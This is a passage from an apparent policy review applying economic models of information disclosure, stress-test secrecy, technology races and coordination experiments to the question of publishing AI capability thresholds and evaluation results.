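Morris and Shin's result also depends on the assumption that matching each other's actions has no value to society. *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2004) instead assumes that each person's investment raises the return for everyone else. The return is (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment and a measures how much investors depend on each other. Investors again rely heavily on public information, which can make investment more volatile. But as long as a is below ½, more precise public information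 always makes investors better off, while more precise private information can make them worse off because it makes them harder for others to predict.

In a second paper, *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007), Angeletos and Pavan explain the disagreement by comparing how strongly players want to match each other with how strong that motive should be for the good of society. In the Morris and Shin model, these values are r and 0, so players coordinate too much. In the investment example, they are a and 2a, so players coordinate too little because they ignore the benefit to others.

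AI safeguards look more like the investment example in at least one respect. Strict access controls at one company achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, so each company's safeguards are worth more when the others have them too. That favours publishing the threshold in words and the promised response, so that developers know what to match. This reasoning depends on developers matching each other's caution. They can also match each other's speed, and then the Morris and Shin case is the better guide.

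The 2007 paper separately treats a worse possibility, that players might choose badly even if they knew everything. Better information, public or private, can then do harm by moving them closer to the wrong choice. Suppose that a developer who puts effort k into racing gains θk but loses k²/2 to the effort, and that the public loses λθk. A developer that knows θ chooses k = θ. Compared with knowing only the average of θ, full information changes average welfare by (½ − λ) times the variance of θ. If the variance is 10 and λ is 0.8, welfare falls by 3. In this example, information is harmful whenever λ is above ½, meaning that the public loses more than half of what the developer gains before subtracting its effort.

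Angeletos and Pavan distinguish news about returns that society shares, which is helpful, from news about the gap between private and social returns, which can be harmful. Publishing the distance to a threshold gives developers both kinds of news. They learn that a danger is near, which may make them careful, and that a commercial prize is near, which may make them hurry. A published description of the threshold is mostly about the danger.

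The 2004 paper also covers investors who depend on each other so strongly that precise public information creates a second, bad equilibrium, as in a run. In the simulations, full transparency is best if investors are likely to settle on the good equilibrium. If they are likely to settle on the bad one, the best policy is to release the most precise information that still leaves only one equilibrium. Angeletos and Pavan call this "constructive ambiguity". An authority using it has to know roughly how precise developers' private information is, and it may not know this.

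### Telling only some of the players

Making public information less precise is a crude way to stop people from overreacting to it. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that an authority should always be as precise as it can, but that under certain conditions it should inform only some people. This limits overreaction because a player who knows that only some of the others have the information has less reason to follow it.

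This can be checked in the Morris and Shin model. If a share P of the players sees the signal, the weight they give it follows the same formula with r × P in place of r. In the worst row of the table above, where α is 0.125, the average squared error is 1.00 if nobody sees the signal, 1.33 if everyone does, and 0.96 if half do. The signal therefore helps slightly when half the players see it, even though it does harm when all of them do. The benefit of limiting the audience shrinks quickly as the signal improves. At α = 1, telling nine-tenths of the players gives an error of 0.67, against 0.68 for telling them all.

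The players in this model are interchangeable, and those left out only guess less accurately. Among a few competing AI companies, telling two of them how close a third is to a threshold would give those two a commercial advantage. The theory supports limited sharing of test results and distances to thresholds more convincingly when the recipients are not rivals.

### Revealing or hiding the test

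The players discussed so far only react to information, but a developer facing a test can also change its AI model to suit the test. Leitner and Williams (2020) analyse this problem for banks in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical crisis and makes it cut its risks if the result is too bad. The regulator's "model" is the set of formulas used to make that estimate.

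A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows ω, the value the risky asset would have in a crisis. The bank always prefers the risky asset, while society prefers it only when ω is high enough. The regulator has only a noisy estimate of ω, called s. A bank with the risky asset passes if s is at or above a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and pay a cost c. The bank always knows the pass mark, and the regulator decides whether to reveal s before the bank chooses.

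Leitner and Williams illustrate their results with an example in which ω and s both run from 0 to 1 and society gains ω − 0.5 when a bank keeps the risky asset. If banks held it exactly when society wanted them to, the average gain would be 0.125. Working through the example gives these results:

1. The regulator reveals s. The bank takes the risky asset whenever s is a pass, even if it knows that the asset is bad. This is gaming, and with the best possible pass mark, 0.5, the average gain is only 0.042.
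2. The regulator hides s, and failing costs the bank 1. A bank with a bad asset now fears failure, so it takes the risk only if ω is above about 0.48. The average gain doubles to 0.083.
3. The regulator hides s, and failing costs the bank 5. Even the best asset has only a 75% chance of passing, which isn't good enough for a bank with so much to lose. No bank takes the risky asset, and the gain is zero.
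4. The regulator still hides s, but lowers the pass mark to 0.17. An asset with ω = 0.5 now has an 83% chance of passing, which is just enough to make the bank willing. The average gain rises to 0.115.

If the regulator hides its estimate, the bank has to use its own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's. Secrecy can also deter the bank from good investments, but the regulator can fix this by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

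Partial disclosure can be better still. A secret test doesn't much worry a bank that has little to lose by failing. The regulator could raise the pass mark, but would then fail more good assets. Instead, it could tell the bank whether the estimate s is very high. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and the regulator announces whether s is above 0.8. For an asset with ω = 0.5, every value of s is equally likely, so the chance of passing is 50% before any announcement. If the bank learns that s is below 0.8, the chance drops to 37.5% and the bank becomes more careful. However, a bank that learns s is above 0.8 knows it will pass and takes the risk regardless. For some banks with little to lose, the best policy combines a fairly hard test with this kind of announcement.

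Secrecy loses its advantage if the regulator must use one pass mark for very different banks. A mark low enough to reassure a bank that strongly fears failing will not restrain one that hardly cares about it, and full disclosure can then be better. Partial disclosure also requires the regulator to follow its own rule. After seeing a very high s, the regulator would prefer to tell the bank that s is low so that the bank stays careful.

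For AI, this is an argument for publishing the trigger point and hiding the test that decides whether a model has reached it. It applies if developers know their models better than the evaluator does, want to release them even when they shouldn't, and have something to lose by failing the test. Secrecy works worst when a developer has little to lose, and developers differ a lot in this respect. A failed test might ruin a start-up with one product but do little harm to a company that earns most of its money from advertising.

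The argument also requires an outside examiner. A company that writes and marks its own test can't hide it from itself, so the result doesn't justify a developer keeping its internal evaluations from the public. Publishing even a few sample questions may also do harm. Leitner and Williams warn that if a regulator shows how its formulas work on hypothetical loan portfolios, banks may crowd into those portfolios because they know how the test will treat them. Developers could similarly concentrate their safety training on whatever the published samples cover.

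### When the developer supplies the evidence

*Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion* (Zhao, 2023) studies a bank that reports on the quality of an asset it already owns. The bank can't change the asset in time for the regulator's test, but it can pay to make a bad asset look more like a good one. The regulator knows more than the bank about the state of the economy, and uses that knowledge to decide how good a report has to be to pass. If the regulator reveals what it knows, the bank can work out the pass mark.

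The bank's return on manipulation is its gain from passing with a bad asset, multiplied by how much manipulation raises its chance of passing. Either factor can have the larger effect.

| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong passes and wrong failures cost about the same** | | |
| Gain from passing × rise in chance | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| **Wrong failures cost much more** | | |
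| Gain from passing × rise in chance | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |

When the economy is equally likely to be good or bad and the regulator keeps quiet, the bank acts on its average return from manipulation, which is 3 in both halves of the table. A bad asset that passes does the most damage in a bad economy. In the upper half, disclosure lowers the return in a bad economy from 3 to 2, so the regulator should disclose. In the lower half, the regulator is so lenient in good times that manipulation hardly helps the bank then. Disclosure would raise the return in a bad economy from 3 to 5 and shift manipulation into bad times, so the regulator should keep its knowledge secret.

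Zhao's general rule is to disclose when the two kinds of mistake, wrongly passing and wrongly failing, are about equally harmful, and otherwise not to. This result is the most relevant to the numerical trigger point, because developers write most of the reports on their own models, and a government may hold intelligence about attackers that determines how much reassurance it needs before it clears one. For catastrophic risks, wrongly passing a model could do far more harm than wrongly delaying it, so the rule favours secrecy. Zhao's formal analysis assumes the opposite, that wrongly failing does more harm on average, but Zhao argues that the main results extend beyond that case.

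The regulator also has to commit to a disclosure rule in advance. Zhao finds that a regulator that decides case by case always discloses and ends up worse off. Revealing the state of the economy reduces manipulation in the case at hand, but the bank then learns when manipulation would benefit it most. Such a commitment avoids this, and the classified cyber threshold that the US government ordered in June 2026 is one way to make it.

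### Announcing a pass instead of a score

After a test, an authority can announce the exact result, a simple pass or fail, or nothing. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) ask which is best when the audience might run. Their policymaker doesn't trust people to settle on the good equilibrium, so she judges each policy by the worst outcome it allows. The best policy leads everybody to take the same action without revealing the exact state. Under some conditions, a pass/fail announcement is enough.

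In the model of a restraint that can collapse, suppose that c = 0.5 and that the errors in developers' private estimates of a limit's strength have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| What the authority announces | Limits that survive in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Those stronger than 0.5 |
| The exact strength | Only those that would survive if everyone defected |
| A pass for limits of at least 0.35 | All that pass |

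Publishing the exact strength makes runs possible again, as in the previous section. Developers learn much less from the pass, but it rules out the weak limits that made them nervous, and each developer knows that the others have ruled them out too. A developer on the borderline now thinks collapse is less likely than not, so it holds. Limits between 0.35 and 0.5 survive, although they would have collapsed if the authority had said nothing.

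If the pass mark is too low, the announcement is almost useless. For example, if the authority passed every limit stronger than 0.2, limits of nearly 0.5 could still collapse. The authority must also be willing to announce failures, which could start a run at once. In the model, this does no harm because those limits would have collapsed anyway, but a government might value the extra months before the collapse.

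Applied to AI, this argument supports publishing only whether any developer is close enough to a threshold to risk crossing it, rather than how close developers are. The statement has to come from someone outside the developers who has seen the evidence and would say so if a developer were too close.

The mathematically best announcement policy is sometimes too strange to use. Inostroza and Pavan show that it may pass some weaker cases while failing stronger ones, and they work out when a simple cutoff is best. Leitner and Williams find something similar in their own model. Their regulator can do better by giving the same message for very high estimates and some very low ones, so that a bank that hears good news stays a little nervous. They note that Goldstein and Leitner had already found this kind of pairing in work on publishing stress test results. An AI safety regulator would have trouble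 explaining to a parliamentary committee why it deliberately gave a dangerous model the same grade as an excellent one.

The timing of disclosure matters as well as its content. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, recommend that an authority stay silent while people are cooperating and release inconclusive public information if they start to lose faith. They show that this policy can make the best outcome the only one, and that the authority would still want to follow it when the time came. For AI limits, that would mean issuing no routine bulletins on how close each developer is, and making a partial disclosure if confidence in the limit began to fall. This is in tension with the policy trap in the previous section, which favored reporting on a fixed schedule.

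## Models of AI races with unknown, private and public capabilities

The models so far leave out the advantage an AI developer can gain by being careless. It may finish sooner if it tests less, and if its system then causes a disaster, its rivals suffer too. Several models of technology races start from this trade-off and show what happens when rivals learn more about each other.

### Teams that can win by taking risks

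*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

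The larger μ is, the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a great deal if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and very little if they range from 0 to 20.

With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

1. **No information.** Teams don't know even their own capability, so both choose the same safety. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1.
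2. **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble.
3. **Public information.** Everyone knows the gap Δ between the two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1.

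The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is dangerous, and ignorance is safest in every row. But companies that test their own models every week can't realistically stay ignorant, so their choice is between private and public information, and either can be safer. With private information, the winner takes big risks only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, the leader takes big risks if the two teams are close, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore worse when capability matters much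 more than risk-taking, but it can be better when enmity and μ are both low. With five teams, the choice between private and public information makes almost no difference.

### How much luck there is in the race

In this model, a team whose score is a hair higher wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have capabilities x₁ and x₂ between 0 and μ, and each chooses its safety. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and the first state wins with probability

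exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues studied. The payoffs are the same as in their model, so if P is the first state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is Ps₁ + (1 − P)(1 − e)s₂.

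The three information settings now work as follows. Let F be the cumulative distribution of a state's capability once luck is included.

- **No information.** Both states choose s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to 1. The term in square brackets gets smaller as luck becomes more important, so safety rises.
- **Private information.** A state with capability x chooses the integral of F(c)^e over all c up to x, divided by F(x)^e, again up to 1. Safety rises with capability, as before.
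- **Public information.** Safety depends on the gap between the states, and there is no general formula. But if the two are exactly level, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, which is worth es × mε/4, and costs it ε/2. These balance at s = 2/(me).

The last formula shows why luck matters so much when capabilities are public. At e = 0.9, two equally capable states choose a safety level of only 0.11 if m is 20, but 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.74 if m is 3. At m = 2 they take no risks, because doing so would improve their chances of winning too little to be worthwhile.

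States that learn each other's capabilities therefore compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they are close. In an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. With private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that don't know how they compare with their rivals. These states are slower to become careful, and luck lets them win more often.

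The figure of 6 applies only to that example. With the same μ and e, the two settings have almost the same risk of disaster (49%) at the other extreme, a perfectly decisive race. If μ rises to 4, public information is clearly worse, with a 21% risk against 8%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. AI developers that mostly scale up known methods fit that description, whereas luck would matter more in a race to find a missing idea. The researchers acknowledge that m is difficult to quantify, so we can't use the model to determine which side of the line today's developers are on.

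Their historical examples are suggestive at best. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. The missile race of the 1950s fits the model less well. The US Air Force built quickly because it believed it was far behind, although by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information because the Soviets never proved their boasts. But American officials thought they knew the size of the gap, and the model predicts that a state that knows it is far behind will ease off when capabilities are public.

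They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. With no information and e = 0.9, states choose 45% less safety if the loser contributes as much to the risk as the winner, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. This extension probably fits AI better, since several companies release powerful models.

Luck also drives the main result on uncertainty in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Unlike in the earlier models, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Let C be its cost, measured in units of the benefit from winning safely. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, the model's formulas give these outcomes:

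| Technological uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, more uncertainty about the technology makes a moratorium easier to sustain. This uncertainty, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness, m, so σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. Both states always know the gap between them, so the model doesn't show whether publishing capabilities makes restraint more or less likely. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture, citing Armstrong and colleagues, that hiding the gap would also help, and the results for less decisive races are a reason to doubt it. In the middle column, where the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other, Roussel and colleagues leave the choice to trust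 and diplomacy.

### When rivals can see and respond

In all of these models, each side chooses only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead advance steadily until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. When that risk is high compared with the gain from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. Stopping is then a strategic complement, a condition that the theory of runs requires but races don't always meet.

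If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and want to stop too. If the news arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If it is short enough, both firms always stop, and under mild conditions the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

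The critical delay may be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, future profits are discounted at 10% a year and the risk of disaster is high. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

Distrust changes this. Suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops, and puts the chance of a rational rival at only 8%. With the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on the average delay:

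| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Possible outcomes for rational firms |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping at once is possible, and endless racing is less likely than in the worst case above |

Faster news does harm at first because a firm loses less by waiting. Each firm would rather continue until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Once news is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive because a rational rival will soon follow. In this example, the harmful middle range of news speeds exists only if firms put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that, faster news never rules out both firms stopping together.

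The firms in this model observe a halt rather than a capability score. The model therefore supports showing quickly that a developer has carried out its promised response, but it doesn't address publishing how capable an AI system is.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), by the same economists, comes closer to the question of distance. In its model, two firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, while firms can develop at any speed up to 1. As long as the most capable model stays at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The firms can either race or "pace", which means advancing together along the threshold.

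In the version most relevant here, each company hides a new AI model for a fixed time before deploying it. Each firm paces until it sees evidence that its rival is not pacing, then races forever. A firm that cheats therefore builds a lead during the hidden period that its rival can never close.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how long that period can be. Suppose that the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. Suppose also that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 45%, that safety advances at half the maximum speed, and that the discount rate is 10% a year.

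| Yearly hazard rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None: pacing fails even with tiny delays |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 25% or more | Any length |

Faster information about internal models helps firms hold back when the danger is moderate. If the danger is very low, firms race no matter how much they can see, and if it is very high, pacing can last even when they see little. But racing is also an equilibrium however long the information is delayed, so transparency makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

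### Why these models disagree about information

Armstrong and colleagues warn against sharing information about capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly recommend it, mainly because the firms in their model can react to each other. If developers choose only once, one that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to compete harder. If they keep making choices, it can also use the knowledge to reward restraint and punish cheating, and the rival considers this when deciding whether to cheat.

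AI developers revise their plans every few months, which favours the models in which developers can react to each other. But punishing a rival works only if the punishment comes in time. If a single training run could give one company an unbeatable lead, the models in which each developer chooses only once would be more realistic, and publishing the fact that two developers are equally capable could be dangerous.

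The models also differ in how much worse a disaster is than losing the race. In the earlier models, when enmity between teams is high, a team sees a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are behind still earn money, but a disaster ends all future profits, so firms have more reason to hold back.

### Announcing that a threshold has been crossed

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a different kind of disclosure. A laboratory has verified evidence that its model is dangerous and can warn the public so that others can protect themselves, for example by patching software. The warning proves the danger without mentioning the laboratory's progress. But more advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up.

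The danger gives the rival less reason to speed up, because the rival could have an accident too. It speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. Advanced laboratories lose more when someone chases them, so they withhold warnings more often. A warning is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the dangerous finding itself.

Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 50%. A chase lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1, and preparing a warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by anywhere from 0 to 10. The table shows what happens when the laboratory's benefit from warning doubles, perhaps because a government pays for reports.

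| | Benefit of 1.4 | Benefit of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 16% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 12% | 24% |
| Chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 20% | 40% |

There are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to set off a chase, so chases become four times as common. The mix of laboratories issuing warnings stays the same. A regulator that looked only at the published reports would miss the extra chases.

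Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to make a shared accident less likely, voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk, even after counting the rival's response. The laboratory would keep quiet if the rival's chase added more risk than the warning removed. This result is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gets outside rewards for warning. Adding a confidential channel can make each public warning less likely to provoke a chase. If the leader is too far ahead to catch, news of its progress discourages the rival instead.

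Some evidence suggests that AI companies respond to such signals. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### From positions to trigger points

Most of these models vary what developers know about each other's positions, but not what they know about the threshold. The teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, and the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can always see the safety threshold. None of the models compares a published trigger point with a secret one, so any conclusion about trigger points is indirect.

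Publishing a threshold is most like revealing developers' positions in the race when others can run the test themselves. If a company announces a threshold of 80% on a public benchmark, anyone can work out how far every released model is from that score. In a decisive race, developers who turn out to be level could then take more risks. If the test and the scores are private, rivals can't work out who is ahead from the 80% figure alone, and the race models give no reason to hide it.

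Pacing gives a reason to publish a common threshold, because firms can punish a departure only if they agree on what counts as one. A threshold described in words may be too vague, since a company could always argue that it hasn't crossed it. A shared trigger point would settle more of these arguments, but only if someone can measure internal models soon enough.

A published threshold would also have to be set at the right level. In the model, danger begins at the safety threshold, so firms that keep to it are safe. If a published threshold is too high, developers could all keep to it and still be in danger, each reassured by the others' compliance.

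These models also can't show whether publishing a trigger point encourages developers to game the tests. When a capability is visible in the models, everyone sees its true value, and no developer can lower a test score without making its AI system less capable.

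## Laboratory experiments on public signals and known thresholds

Several laboratory experiments compare a known threshold with an uncertain one, which none of the race models does. Others test the warning from global games theory that public information can make runs harder to predict. In both kinds, economists put volunteers, mostly students, into a simplified version of the situation and pay them according to how well they do.

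### A currency attack in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned Morris and Shin's model of a currency attack into a game for groups of 15. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), reports on 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each decision, a student could take a safe payment of 20 or 50 points or join an attack. If enough students joined, each of them received Y points; otherwise they received nothing. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y raised the reward and lowered the number of students needed. In most sessions, an attack needed nine students when Y was 44 but only five when it was 60.

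Everyone saw Y in the public sessions, while in the private sessions each student saw a different number within 10 points of it. Every student made 160 decisions, learned the results after every ten, and earned roughly €14 to €22.

As the theory predicts, nearly all the students attacked above some cut-off and played safe below it. The table gives the cut-offs for the main version of the game.

| | Safe payment of 20 | Safe payment of 50 |
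|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs that theory allows with public information | 20 to 76 | 50 to 76 |
| Cut-off that theory predicts with private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Average cut-off with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Average cut-off with private information | 42.0 | 57.0 |

Cut-offs varied about as much from group to group with public information as with private information, even though any cut-off in the top row is an equilibrium when information is public, so groups could have differed widely. Heinemann and colleagues also looked at each group's results under each safe payment. A single value of Y cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of 26 cases with public information, but in only 9 of 24 with private information, partly because private readings contain random errors. The gap between the highest Y up to which attacks always failed and the lowest Y from which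 they always succeeded averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with private information. Heinemann and colleagues concluded that public information isn't destabilising in the sense that the theory suggests.

Public information made attacks slightly more common. It lowered the level at which attacks began to succeed by about 2.5 points, which raised the chance of a successful attack by 3 percentage points.

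This happened because a successful attack paid every student more than playing safe, and public information helped the groups get closer to the outcome that was best for all of them. Heinemann and colleagues point out that the same tendency should protect a troubled company from a run by its lenders, who all do better if they keep lending. In the theory of runs, players consider only their own gain from defecting, but the students also seemed to care which outcome was better for the whole group. The experiment suggests that public information would help keep an AI limit in place if developers would all rather be restrained together than race, but would help them break it if they would all rather be free of it.

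The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of publication. The public information was exact, unlike the private information, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from everyone seeing the same number and how much from the number being exact. The computer also drew a new Y for every decision, so nobody had to decide, after bad news about an arrangement that had lasted for years, whether to keep to it.

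Public signals can also influence people when they contain no information. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer ran a coordination game with random signals unrelated to the payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, players began to follow them. Highly correlated private signals sometimes had the same effect, even though following them isn't an equilibrium. So a dramatic but uninformative announcement about a rival's progress might influence several developers at once.

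### How much people rely on public news

The theoretical case against vague announcements assumes that people give public information extra weight because they know that others have seen it too. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, measured this weight with 288 participants, mainly students in Strasbourg. In each round, the computer paired them at random and drew a hidden number. Both players saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private one, all within 10 of the hidden number. Each player then chose a number and lost points for its distance from the hidden number, her partner's choice, or both. As before, r is the weight on matching the partner's choice.

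| Weight on matching (r) | Weight on the public hint in equilibrium | Weight players gave it | Weight after two steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Players relied more on the public hint when matching mattered more, but by less than the theory predicts. The last column shows how a player would respond if she assumed that her partner simply made the best guess at the hidden number. Most groups with r at 0.25 or 0.5 relied on the public hint even less than that.

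This weakens the argument for staying silent. Cornand and Heinemann show that if people stop after two steps of reasoning, a more precise public signal never makes them worse off in the Morris and Shin model. In the worst case from the earlier table, publishing raised the average squared error from 1.00 to 1.33. With two-step players, publishing would lower it from 1.00 to 0.94.

Experienced players might rely more on public news. In some sessions, players had to guess their partner's estimate of the hidden number. Players who did this early gave their own private hint a weight of 0.43, while others who did it after 45 rounds of play gave it 0.28, close to the correct weight of 0.25. AI executives have watched each other for years, so they may be better than newcomers at judging how rivals will take an announcement. But when r was 0.25 or 0.5, players' choices showed no trend towards equilibrium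 over 30 rounds.

When only matching counted (r = 1), pairs with only a public hint averaged 92 points out of a possible 100, while pairs with only private hints averaged 10. This supports publishing a common description of a threshold if developers mainly need to know what the others will treat as the line.

### Exact signals and vague ones

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino varied how exact the players' information was. They had 202 students in New York play 50 rounds in fixed pairs. Each player could do nothing and get 0, or pay 18 to take a risky action that returned θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, the action succeeded only if both players took it. Each player saw θ with a private error.

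| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted cut-off | Observed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 21.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 |

Better information mostly made players in this game bolder, although theory predicted it would make them more cautious. With exact information, more than three-quarters of them chose 18, the cut-off that was best for the pair. With an error of 1, players earned an average of 34.5 per round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by playing the equilibrium. With an error of 20, they earned slightly less than they would have in equilibrium.

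The likely reason is that players misjudged their partners. When Szkup and Trevino asked players what they expected their partners to do, those with precise information were too optimistic that their partner would join in, and those with vague information were too pessimistic. Players apparently confused certainty about the situation with certainty about what their partner would do.

Precision encouraged joint action in this experiment even though the signals were private. Precision may therefore explain part of the difference that Heinemann and colleagues found between exact public and noisy private information. The result also suggests that a developer trying to get others to join a halt should give them exact evidence of the danger, because a vague warning could leave each of them doubting that the rest will act.

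### Saying what you will do

Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* describes an experiment on communication by Qu (2013) with groups of 12. Each player could keep 500 points or invest, which paid 1,000 if enough others invested and nothing otherwise. In one version, players first announced whether they intended to invest, and everyone saw how many had said yes. Most said yes unless the required number was very high, and the groups did better than groups that couldn't communicate. In another version, players traded assets that paid out according to whether the investment succeeded. The public market price also helped players coordinate, but they settled on a worse outcome than groups without a market.

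Non-binding statements can therefore help a group start something together. But players in this game had little reason to lie, because a player who kept the 500 points gained nothing when others invested. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits when its rivals halt, even if it doesn't halt itself.

### Groups that must reach a threshold together

Barrett and Dannenberg studied groups that have to contribute enough to prevent a shared disaster. They had climate change in mind, but the design fits any danger that begins at a certain point. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but uncertainty about where it begins had a much larger effect. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they looked for the amount of uncertainty that makes cooperation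 fail.

Five hundred students in Magdeburg took part in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150, which the computer drew after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges.

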